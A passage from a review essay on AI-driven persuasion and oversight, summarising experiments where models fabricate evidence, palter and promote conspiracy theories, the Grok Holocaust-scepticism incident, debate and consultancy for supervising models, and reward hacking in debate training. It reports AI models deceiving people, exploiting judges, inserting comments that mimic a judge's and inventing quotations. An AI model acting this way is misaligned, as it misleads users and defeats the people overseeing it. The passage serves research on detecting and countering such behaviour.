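Yeo and colleagues then tested their eight tactics on 602 people, most of them in the United States. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments of 250 to 300 words, each designed to use a single tactic. The arguments covered ten subjects, including space tourism, lab-grown meat and drone registration. Separate groups read factual arguments without deception or arguments that combined three tactics. For each subject, participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument about it, and rated it again. Five of the ten arguments supported the participant's existing view and five opposed it.

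An argument "succeeded" if the rating moved at all in the intended direction. Four tactics succeeded significantly more often when they opposed the reader's view:

| Tactic | Success when opposing the reader's view | Success when supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or selective evidence | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 57.3% | 28.2% |
| Misuse of authority | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| Changing the subject or attacking opponents | 39.0% | 27.3% |

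A reader who went from 7 to 6 would count as a success, so the 57.3% figure doesn't mean that most readers changed sides. The difference between the two columns is also partly due to the scale, because a reader who starts at 6 can move only one point toward stronger agreement but five points in the other direction. Even if people changed their ratings at random, more of them would probably move away from a strong opinion than toward a stronger one.

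The comparison with the factual arguments avoids this problem because readers of both the deceptive and factual arguments used the same scale. When the argument opposed the reader's view, exploiting uncertainty changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did, and so did using invented or selective evidence. Combining three tactics worked no better than using the strongest one alone.

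Raising doubt worked better here than in the Dutch nitrogen experiment, where a politician's questions didn't make people disbelieve a report. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of topics. The Dutch had been hearing about nitrogen for years, while Yeo and colleagues picked the ten topics on which the largest share of people had started out neutral. In their experiment, participants who said they were more familiar with a topic were harder to persuade, and this association was almost twice as strong for uncertainty exploitation (−0.67) as for invented or selective evidence (−0.36). Someone who knows the evidence on drones can answer a demand to disprove a claim about them, but may not spot an invented statistic without knowing the real one.

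To learn how the arguments worked, the researchers asked ten more people to think aloud while reading. They concluded that uncertainty exploitation moved people's attention from the present to a future they couldn't check, and from personal concerns to risks for society. One participant said that such arguments gain force because "no one knows the future". Another had thought about drones mainly in terms of privacy and hidden cameras, and became more supportive of regulation after reading the model's point about collisions with aircraft.

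Drones can collide with aircraft, and this is a sensible reason to regulate them, so that reader may have changed their mind because of a good point they hadn't considered. The experiment can't separate the effect of shifting the burden of proof from the effect of the new information in the same arguments. It also used only 20 arguments per tactic (one for each side of each subject), so the content of a few could have affected the result.

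The topics were policies on which reasonable people disagree. Neither "lab-grown meat should be sold" nor its opposite is false in the way that "smoking doesn't cause cancer" is. The experiment therefore shows that models can change opinions with arguments of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the tactic helps advocates of false conclusions more than advocates of true ones.

One participant who thought aloud wanted the model to point out flaws in their reasoning, and another wanted it to present both sides. Yeo and colleagues worry that a deceptive model could comply with such requests and make users feel they had reviewed both sides while still steering them. That would imitate scrutiny much more closely than anything in the experiment, where people read one finished argument on each subject and couldn't reply.

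### Does more manipulation change more minds?

In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but barely changed the results. The table shows what participants did after talking to the model or reading the cards. "Changed sides" covers only participants who initially opposed the position presented to them.

| | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
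|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards, but the results differed only slightly between the two sets of instructions, and chance could easily explain the differences. Gemini seems to have persuaded people mostly by means other than the eight tactics. The instructions did matter in the health experiments, where 55% of participants changed sides when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only a goal. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so we can't tell which ones, if any, helped.

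In the policy conversations, participants were more likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction when it cast doubt on their environment or maligned an out-group, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. This is the only result here that links a model casting doubt on other sources to belief change during a real conversation.

This evidence is weak, though. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made. Eight tactics and four outcomes would give 32 comparisons, but they made fewer because they left out the rarest tactics. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two of 32 to look significant by chance. They also had to revise the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

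Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that doubt caused the change, because Gemini chose when to use each tactic. If a participant complained about biased newspapers, Gemini might have agreed and cast more doubt on them, and that participant might have been easy to persuade anyway. If another participant kept resisting, Gemini might have turned to fear or guilt. Both patterns would produce these correlations even if none of the tactics worked. Researchers could test this by randomly telling Gemini to use only doubt in some conversations and only fear in others.

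### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conclusions that were nearly all false. Their four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the model it could make up evidence.

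One participant was unsure whether the government was controlling people's behavior with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from planes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and the participant began to write about standing up to people in power. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected its false claims, explaining for instance that the trails are contrails. The participant's belief then fell to 10.

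That was an extreme case. The table shows the average change in belief for six combinations of model and instructions, and the share of the model's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
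| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Most of these models were about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. However, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Corrections in the same experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. But the corrections came immediately, and the researchers had told participants that the model might have misled them. People persuaded by a chatbot outside the experiment may never get a correction or a warning.

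A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly wouldn't argue for the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote them, and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by an average of 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. Because models can differ this much, a finding about one model may not apply to another, or to a later version of the same one.

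These results provide little direct evidence about skeptical language. Costello and colleagues measured whether the model tried to persuade, how accurate its claims were and what participants would post online, but they didn't count how often it told people to question official accounts. They instructed it to build the strongest possible case and argue as a confident expert. It probably still cast some doubt on official accounts, since conspiracy theories reject them, but it was persuasive in these conversations while arguing as an expert with evidence rather than as someone "just asking questions".

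Participants also seemed to like the model that misled them. In the experiment with safeguards removed, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it debunked it. They found the promoter more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the promoter, though they rated the two about equally unbiased. Ratings were similar with standard GPT-4o, but the promoter's advantage in trust was too small to rule out chance. The paper's pooled summary of all four experiments gives the debunker higher ratings and doesn't explain the conflict, so the promoter's advantage may not hold for other models.

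Participants may have rated the promoting model higher because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, which it could encourage while the debunking model had to disagree. A model that raises doubts can benefit in the same way, because people like to hear that they are right to have questions, whether or not those questions have good answers.

Participants' public behavior changed less than their private beliefs. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they talked to a debunker. After they talked to a promoter, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but chance could explain either increase. People may hesitate to publicly endorse a claim they have only just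 started to believe, and posting it as a question might feel safer.

### Misleading people with true statements

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model was meant to promote a theory but didn't really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points on average.

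In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory and still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues think it was paltering, meaning that it picked out suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. For example, a model could argue that NASA faked the Moon landings by truthfully pointing out that NASA probably erased the original Apollo 11 data tapes and that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union. It could then raise the question of what the tapes might have shown. None of this would be false, but it would leave out that recordings of the broadcast survive and that scientists still bounce lasers off reflectors the astronauts left on the Moon.

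Models also mislead with true statements when they are free to lie, and they evidently don't need many false claims to promote a false conclusion. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, close to the average of 11.9. Models that lied more weren't consistently more persuasive, either. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by seven points more. Only three models in that experiment usually promoted the theories, and they differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that lying is useless.

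Skeptical language is well suited to paltering because a question isn't true or false. The fact-checking system in these experiments kept only specific, checkable claims, so it left out opinions and rhetoric, which could include a lot of skeptical language. Similarly, a model instructed to be truthful can write "what were they hiding?" without breaking the instruction, unless the instruction also covers what the question implies.

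Yet instructing GPT-4o to argue truthfully did reduce belief in the theories, which suggests that hints and questions couldn't fully replace its invented evidence. But GPT-4o may not have tried to replace it that way, because its instructions didn't suggest raising doubts.

### Do facts matter more than rhetoric?

Models may persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, in which case skeptical language would account for only a small part of their effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models randomly chosen instructions, counted the factual claims the models made under each, and compared these counts with participants' political opinions after the conversations. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the factual richness of the responses mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its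 arguments to the listener.

Because the instructions were assigned at random, the participants' behavior can't explain why some worked better than others. But an instruction that makes a model give more facts may also make it sound more confident or organized, so some of the effect could come from style.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on style. In their first experiment, 1,242 people acted as either quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose the assigned answer. Quiz takers got 70.2% of the answers right when working alone, 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. DeepSeek v3 was also better than people at arguing for wrong answers, but had no clear advantage at arguing for right ones.

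Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human ones and used harder words. They also contained more terms of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". An exploratory analysis considered five features of the text together, and only these terms helped account for Claude's advantage. Message length and hedging didn't clearly do so. The analysis counted words from fixed lists without regard to context and couldn't explain all of the advantage, so extreme words may stand in for something else about how Claude writes.

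The two findings may apply to different situations. Claude wrote only about 70 words per quiz question, which leaves little room for evidence, and quiz takers had to choose quickly between two answers. A confident tone may decide such a choice. Standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words in a typical conversation about a conspiracy theory, including around a dozen checkable claims about the theory itself, and the claims may matter more at that length.

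"Facts" here means statements that look like facts. Yeo and colleagues' most successful tactic was to invent or select evidence, and readers didn't have to believe the details for it to work. One participant called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible, which is roughly what we would expect from Nguyen's account of clarity. Checking individual figures won't help much unless people also reconsider the conclusion.

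Sounding certain can reduce a persuader's influence once people notice a mistake. Over the ten questions, quiz takers' compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while human persuaders kept their influence. Overall compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after it had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right one. A model that only raised doubts might have lost less, as the questioning politician did in the Dutch experiment. This would matter most for a chatbot that people use every day, since a damaged reputation has little effect when a model talks to someone only once.

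None of these experiments gave people the same claims with and without skeptical language. An experiment that did, using questions with known answers and models arguing for both the right and the wrong side, would show how much the language adds and whether it helps the wrong side more. For now, the case that skeptical language helps models persuade rests mainly on Yeo and colleagues' arguments about policy, and there is stronger evidence that models can persuade without it.

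### Grok and the Holocaust death toll

The models in these experiments were following researchers' instructions, but in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used skeptical language about the Holocaust in an ordinary public exchange. Asked how many Jews the Nazis killed, it gave the accepted figure of six million but added that it was "sceptical of these figures without primary evidence", as Kassam (2025) reported in *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*. The Decoder (2025) dates the answer to May 15 and reports that Grok attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested that people might have manipulated it for political reasons. Grok also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable", according to The Independent, which noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

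Historians have had primary evidence for decades, including Nazi reports, deportation lists and population records from before and after the war, so a request for it only sounds rigorous. Their estimates of the death toll mostly fall between five and six million. Grok later wrote that it now agreed with the historical consensus, but maintained that there was "academic debate on exact figures" (The Express Tribune, 2025). Historians do debate the exact figures, but a reader who isn't given the range could imagine that they disagree far more than they do.

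Grok gave contradictory explanations for its answer. One reply, reported in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial*, attributed it to an unauthorized change on May 14 that had made Grok "question mainstream narratives". Replies quoted by Futurism described the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical", and elsewhere Grok attributed it to a rogue employee. A chatbot's explanations of its own behavior are poor evidence even when they are consistent, because it can generate a plausible one from news reports and posts without any information about what changed inside the company.

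xAI did say that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That statement followed a separate incident in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a racist conspiracy theory. The Decoder noted that xAI hadn't said whether the same change caused the Holocaust answer.

The company then published Grok's standing instructions, which told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". These might also explain the answer, since a model could follow them by doubting a well-established number simply because mainstream sources report it. We can't tell from one answer whether the standing instructions, the unauthorized change or something else was responsible. The instructions could also do some good, for example by making a model check a government's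 claims before repeating them, but only if the model was equally skeptical of claims from outside the mainstream.

The incident shows that a widely used chatbot can produce this kind of doubt without a user asking it to argue for anything, but not how often this happens or whether any readers came to doubt the death toll. By the next day, Grok was citing Nazi records and survivors' testimony in support of the six million figure, though those records had already been available when its earlier answer included a call for primary evidence.

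## Does hearing both sides help a judge see through it?

Hearing both sides usually helps people. In four experiments, human judges who heard two opposed advocates were nine or ten percentage points more accurate than judges who heard only one. Models acting as judges have benefited less reliably. Nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from seeing through skeptical language, because none of these experiments recorded how often the advocates used it.

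### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most experiments since then have followed roughly these steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign each answer to an advocate.
2. Both advocates write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
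3. In later rounds, they criticize each other's arguments and defend their own. In some experiments, the judge can also ask them questions.
4. The judge picks an answer and says how confident they are.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single advocate, who defends the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of a common method for training chatbots. In that method, people rate a model's answers and may reward one that only sounds right.

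Debate rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, because a convincing lie has to fit all the evidence and a single contradiction can refute it. For example, if an advocate claims that a town tested its water only at the treatment works, an opponent who has read the report can refute this by quoting the page that lists thirty kitchen taps among the test sites.

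A question such as "What happened to the earlier samples?" is harder to refute than a statement because it doesn't claim anything. Debate partly solves this problem by giving each advocate a definite answer to defend. But it also makes doubt more powerful, because when a judge knows that exactly one of two answers is right, discrediting one proves the other. In public life, discrediting the official account of the September 11 attacks wouldn't prove that the government carried them out.

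### Judges who couldn't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The human advocates had read the stories, and most were members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

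*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but replaced the human advocates with models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Making the advocates more persuasive raised the model judge's accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, presumably because nobody contradicts a persuasive consultant.

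In both experiments, advocates could quote the story, and software marked exact quotations so the judge knew they were real. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did worse in both formats without these quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Without verified evidence, a wrong-side advocate could invent another story. The readers of two letters about tap water are in that weaker position, since neither letter includes verified extracts from the council's files.

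### One question, with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for the same question in both formats. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents, and the judge had to decide why. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the wrong-side advocate quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favored any disturbance near the United States. After the opening arguments, the judge leaned 70% toward the wrong answer. The wrong-side advocate then claimed to be "a little confused" about why the opponent had mentioned an ambulance, and "not sure" it was relevant. The ambulance was relevant because Pashkov had left a stolen car where the ambulances parked, with an invoice inside that he had taken from the Cubans. The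 opponent quoted this passage and pointed out that it came after the sale. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer.

The advocate for the correct side also cast doubt, complaining that the other side had no direct evidence linking the Cubans to the Americans. A judge who distrusted anyone expressing doubt would have had to distrust both advocates.

The consultant in the other transcript was cheerful and cooperative while defending the wrong answer for eleven turns. When the judge asked what evidence a dishonest advocate might use for the other answer, the consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but said it would take some spin to make a case from that. The consultant also called the end of the story "extremely confusing", and typed out a sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice but never mentioned where he put it later. The judge suspected that the consultant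 was hiding something, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

Much of this was paltering, since the consultant misled the judge largely with real extracts from the story. The deception also looked like open-mindedness. In feedback sessions, participants noted that when a judge asks for opposing evidence, a dishonest consultant can say there is none or can "act compliant", especially once the judge becomes suspicious. They advised judges not to believe an advocate just because the advocate engages with them.

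Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts don't show how often wrong-side advocates profess confusion or encourage doubt, and nobody has counted. Michael and colleagues did sort the wrong judgments by cause, and blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of them in each format, or about two cases per format. Khan and colleagues also sorted 161 wrong judgments by cause. Neither list has a category for appeals to doubt. The closest is Khan and colleagues' "judge too trusting", which applied to 14% of the wrong judgments in consultancies.

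Michael and colleagues have released their debates, so someone could still count the appeals to doubt made by right-side and wrong-side advocates.

### What an opponent can expose

An opponent is especially useful against selective scrutiny, as with the critic who looked for flaws only in the studies that favored a drug. A judge who hears only this critic would have to think to ask about the unfavorable studies. An opponent has a reason to check them and, if some have the same flaw, can say so without accusing the critic of bad faith or knowing whether the critic was sincere.

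Hearing both sides helps only if the opponent finds the flaw and points it out. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the advocate for the correct answer had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong. Judges who hear a weak opponent may also become too confident, because they think they have heard the best case for the other side.

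### When the doubts cancel out

Two advocates who only cast doubt on each other can leave a judge with no basis for choosing between them. Michael and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 models debate the question about Pashkov. Both models quoted the same line about a disturbance near the United States and disagreed about what it meant. The model defending the wrong answer added that the text contained "no explicit evidence" that the Cubans were only scapegoats, although the same model later quoted the discovery of the invoice. The judge's confidence stayed at 50% round after round. Across all the GPT-4 debates, judges gained almost no information per round.

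A long argument can cause a stalemate even if both advocates are skilled. In experiments from 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument from so many small steps that both debaters knew it was wrong but neither could say where. Suppose one step in twenty is false and the judge has time to check only one, chosen at random. The judge will find nothing wrong 95% of the time. If the judge initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be flawed, a clean check should lower that only to 49%. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which anyone could say about any argument. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem, but their questions were about short stories that advocates could quote.

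Being undecided is sometimes the right response. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who is 99% sure scores almost 0 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people, so the average consultancy judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

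Outside an experiment, though, a stalemate may be all one side wants. The tobacco companies, for example, only needed smokers to think the experts disagreed.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of those beliefs. "Skeptical" here refers to what people believed, not to how they argued. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true after hearing from GPT-4o models that could cite scientific sources. Mainstream beliefs didn't guarantee right answers. For example, someone who thinks masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

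Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and skeptical judges both improved by about seven points after a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

The groups differed mainly in how they dealt with a lone consultant. The table shows how often judges switched to the consultant's answer when the consultant disagreed with them.

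| | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 78% | 72% |
| Consultant was wrong | 61% | 39% |

The skeptical judges mostly resisted the consultants who were wrong, so in these sessions they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of everything. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, and each person judged several claims, so this may not hold up, but it is a reason not to assume that people who doubt official accounts are easier to mislead. The mainstream judges were weakest at keeping a right answer, and hearing an opponent helped them most with that. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

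*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote from.

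People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who dealt with a consultant slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks, because people who changed their answers at random would also have moved from 41% toward 50%, and 57.6% of roughly 90 people isn't clearly better than guessing. Another group, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. The two groups combined reached 61.3%, which is harder to attribute to luck. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

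| Experiment with human judges | Advocates | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The gap between the formats is similar in every row, even though the questions differed greatly in difficulty. The lower scores in the last two rows suggest that an opponent doesn't fully make up for missing quotations or a judge's existing beliefs, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

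### Models as judges

In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped some of the models used as judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

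Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief about the subject. After a debate, Claude's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The instruction told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but change their answers if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some may have recognized a good argument and still kept to the assigned viewpoint. Rahman and colleagues had better results with models that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, these models judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with models as judges.

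A good judge should also keep a right answer when someone questions it without giving a reason. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. Such a reply contains no information about which answer is right, since anyone can give it to any answer. If a model gets 80% of two-choice questions right and then switches 46% of its answers regardless of whether they were right, its accuracy falls to 52%.

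Those models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But in 2025, Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found a related weakness in the leading models of the time. The models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Casual objections also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the casual ones gave no justification. This suggests that the models were partly deferring to the user. If so, a debate transcript is safer for a model judge than a conversation with one doubter, because neither debater is the user.

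Models can also give way to each other. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had all read. Outvoted copies gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 27.8% to 11.1% in panels of seven. All these judges had heard each other's reasons, so they weren't responding to a bare challenge.

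### Arguing against one's own beliefs

If lying is hard, models might argue less well for positions they don't hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. They first asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

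All four models won more often when defending their own views. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without information about which side matched a model's view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also attacked the opposing position more.

This supports the premise of debate less than it seems to. The judge usually picked the same side no matter which models were debating, so its own views probably mattered a lot. If chatbots tend to share moral views, a model defending its own view was often also defending the judge's. The finding about attacks is more relevant to skeptical language, since an advocate with little to say for its own position may concentrate on attacking the other one. But nobody has shown that this holds for questions of fact, and an advocate who is right also has good reason to attack.

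When the two models took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Whoever speaks last can raise a doubt that the other side has no chance to answer.

### Training a model to find fault

The experiments so far used debate to help a judge choose an answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is rewarded when a second model, the judge, approves of its answers. The first model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking.

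Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers, which would be impossible for questions nobody can check, raised accuracy to 77.3%.

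Less encouragingly, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training that a solution was right, though it often had early on. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, but training for reward overrode this. A critic told simply to attack ended up behaving the same way.

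This comes close to imitating scrutiny, because the critic learned to object whether or not the solution was correct. The critic still made the training more reliable. The judge checked the mathematics step by step, and quibbles about wording rarely won a majority of its votes. So a judge can benefit from an insincere critic if the judge can check the criticism.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more accurate, although the replies became accusatory and full of capital letters. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, much like a Gish gallop. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless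 something restrains them. They also expect plausible but bad arguments to be harder to catch on questions that, unlike these math problems, have no checkable answer.

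## Can people be trained to tell imitation from scrutiny?

Nobody has tested whether training helps people tell imitation from genuine scrutiny. Training against misinformation in general often makes people believe false claims less, but researchers disagree about whether trainees get better at separating false claims from true ones or only become more suspicious of both.

### More accurate or more suspicious?

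Psychologists separate discrimination from response bias with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who calls every blip a plane will never miss one, but isn't telling planes from other blips. Batailler and colleagues applied the theory to judgments of news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

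Imagine a judge who reads a series of doubts and calls each one genuine or an imitation. A hit is an imitation that the judge correctly calls one. A false alarm is a genuine doubt that the judge calls an imitation. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 50% it is 0, for 84% about 1, and for 16% about −1. The theory assumes that each doubt seems suspicious to the judge to some degree, and that the levels of suspicion for imitations and for genuine doubts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The judge also has a cutoff for calling something an imitation, and c is its distance from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative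 c means the judge is quick to suspect imitation.

Here is an invented example of a training course that seems to work:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70% | 80% |
| False alarms | 30% | 42% |
| d′ | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 | 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.32 |

The trainee is no better at telling imitation from scrutiny and has only lowered the cutoff for calling a doubt an imitation. If 100 of every 1,000 doubts are imitations, the trainee now catches 10 more of them but wrongly accuses 108 more honest people. A researcher who tested the trainee only on imitations would report a ten-point improvement.

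Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. A bank that loses a lot of money to each fraud may be willing to question many honest customers. But most people don't start out gullible, at least about news. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay's slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarize 303 comparisons from earlier research. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of them, and made more mistakes about true news than about false news in 203.

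### Teaching people the techniques

The best-known training method is inoculation, also called prebunking. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus. The trainer warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and refutes it (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025, *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*). Recent versions teach people to recognize manipulation techniques instead of refuting particular claims, so one lesson can cover many subjects.

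Diethelm and McKee describe five tactics of denialism, known by the acronym FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. The cognitive scientist John Cook has turned the list into teaching material, especially about climate change. A lesson on impossible expectations might explain why no study could have satisfied the cigarette companies, then ask students to find the same demand in an argument about global warming.

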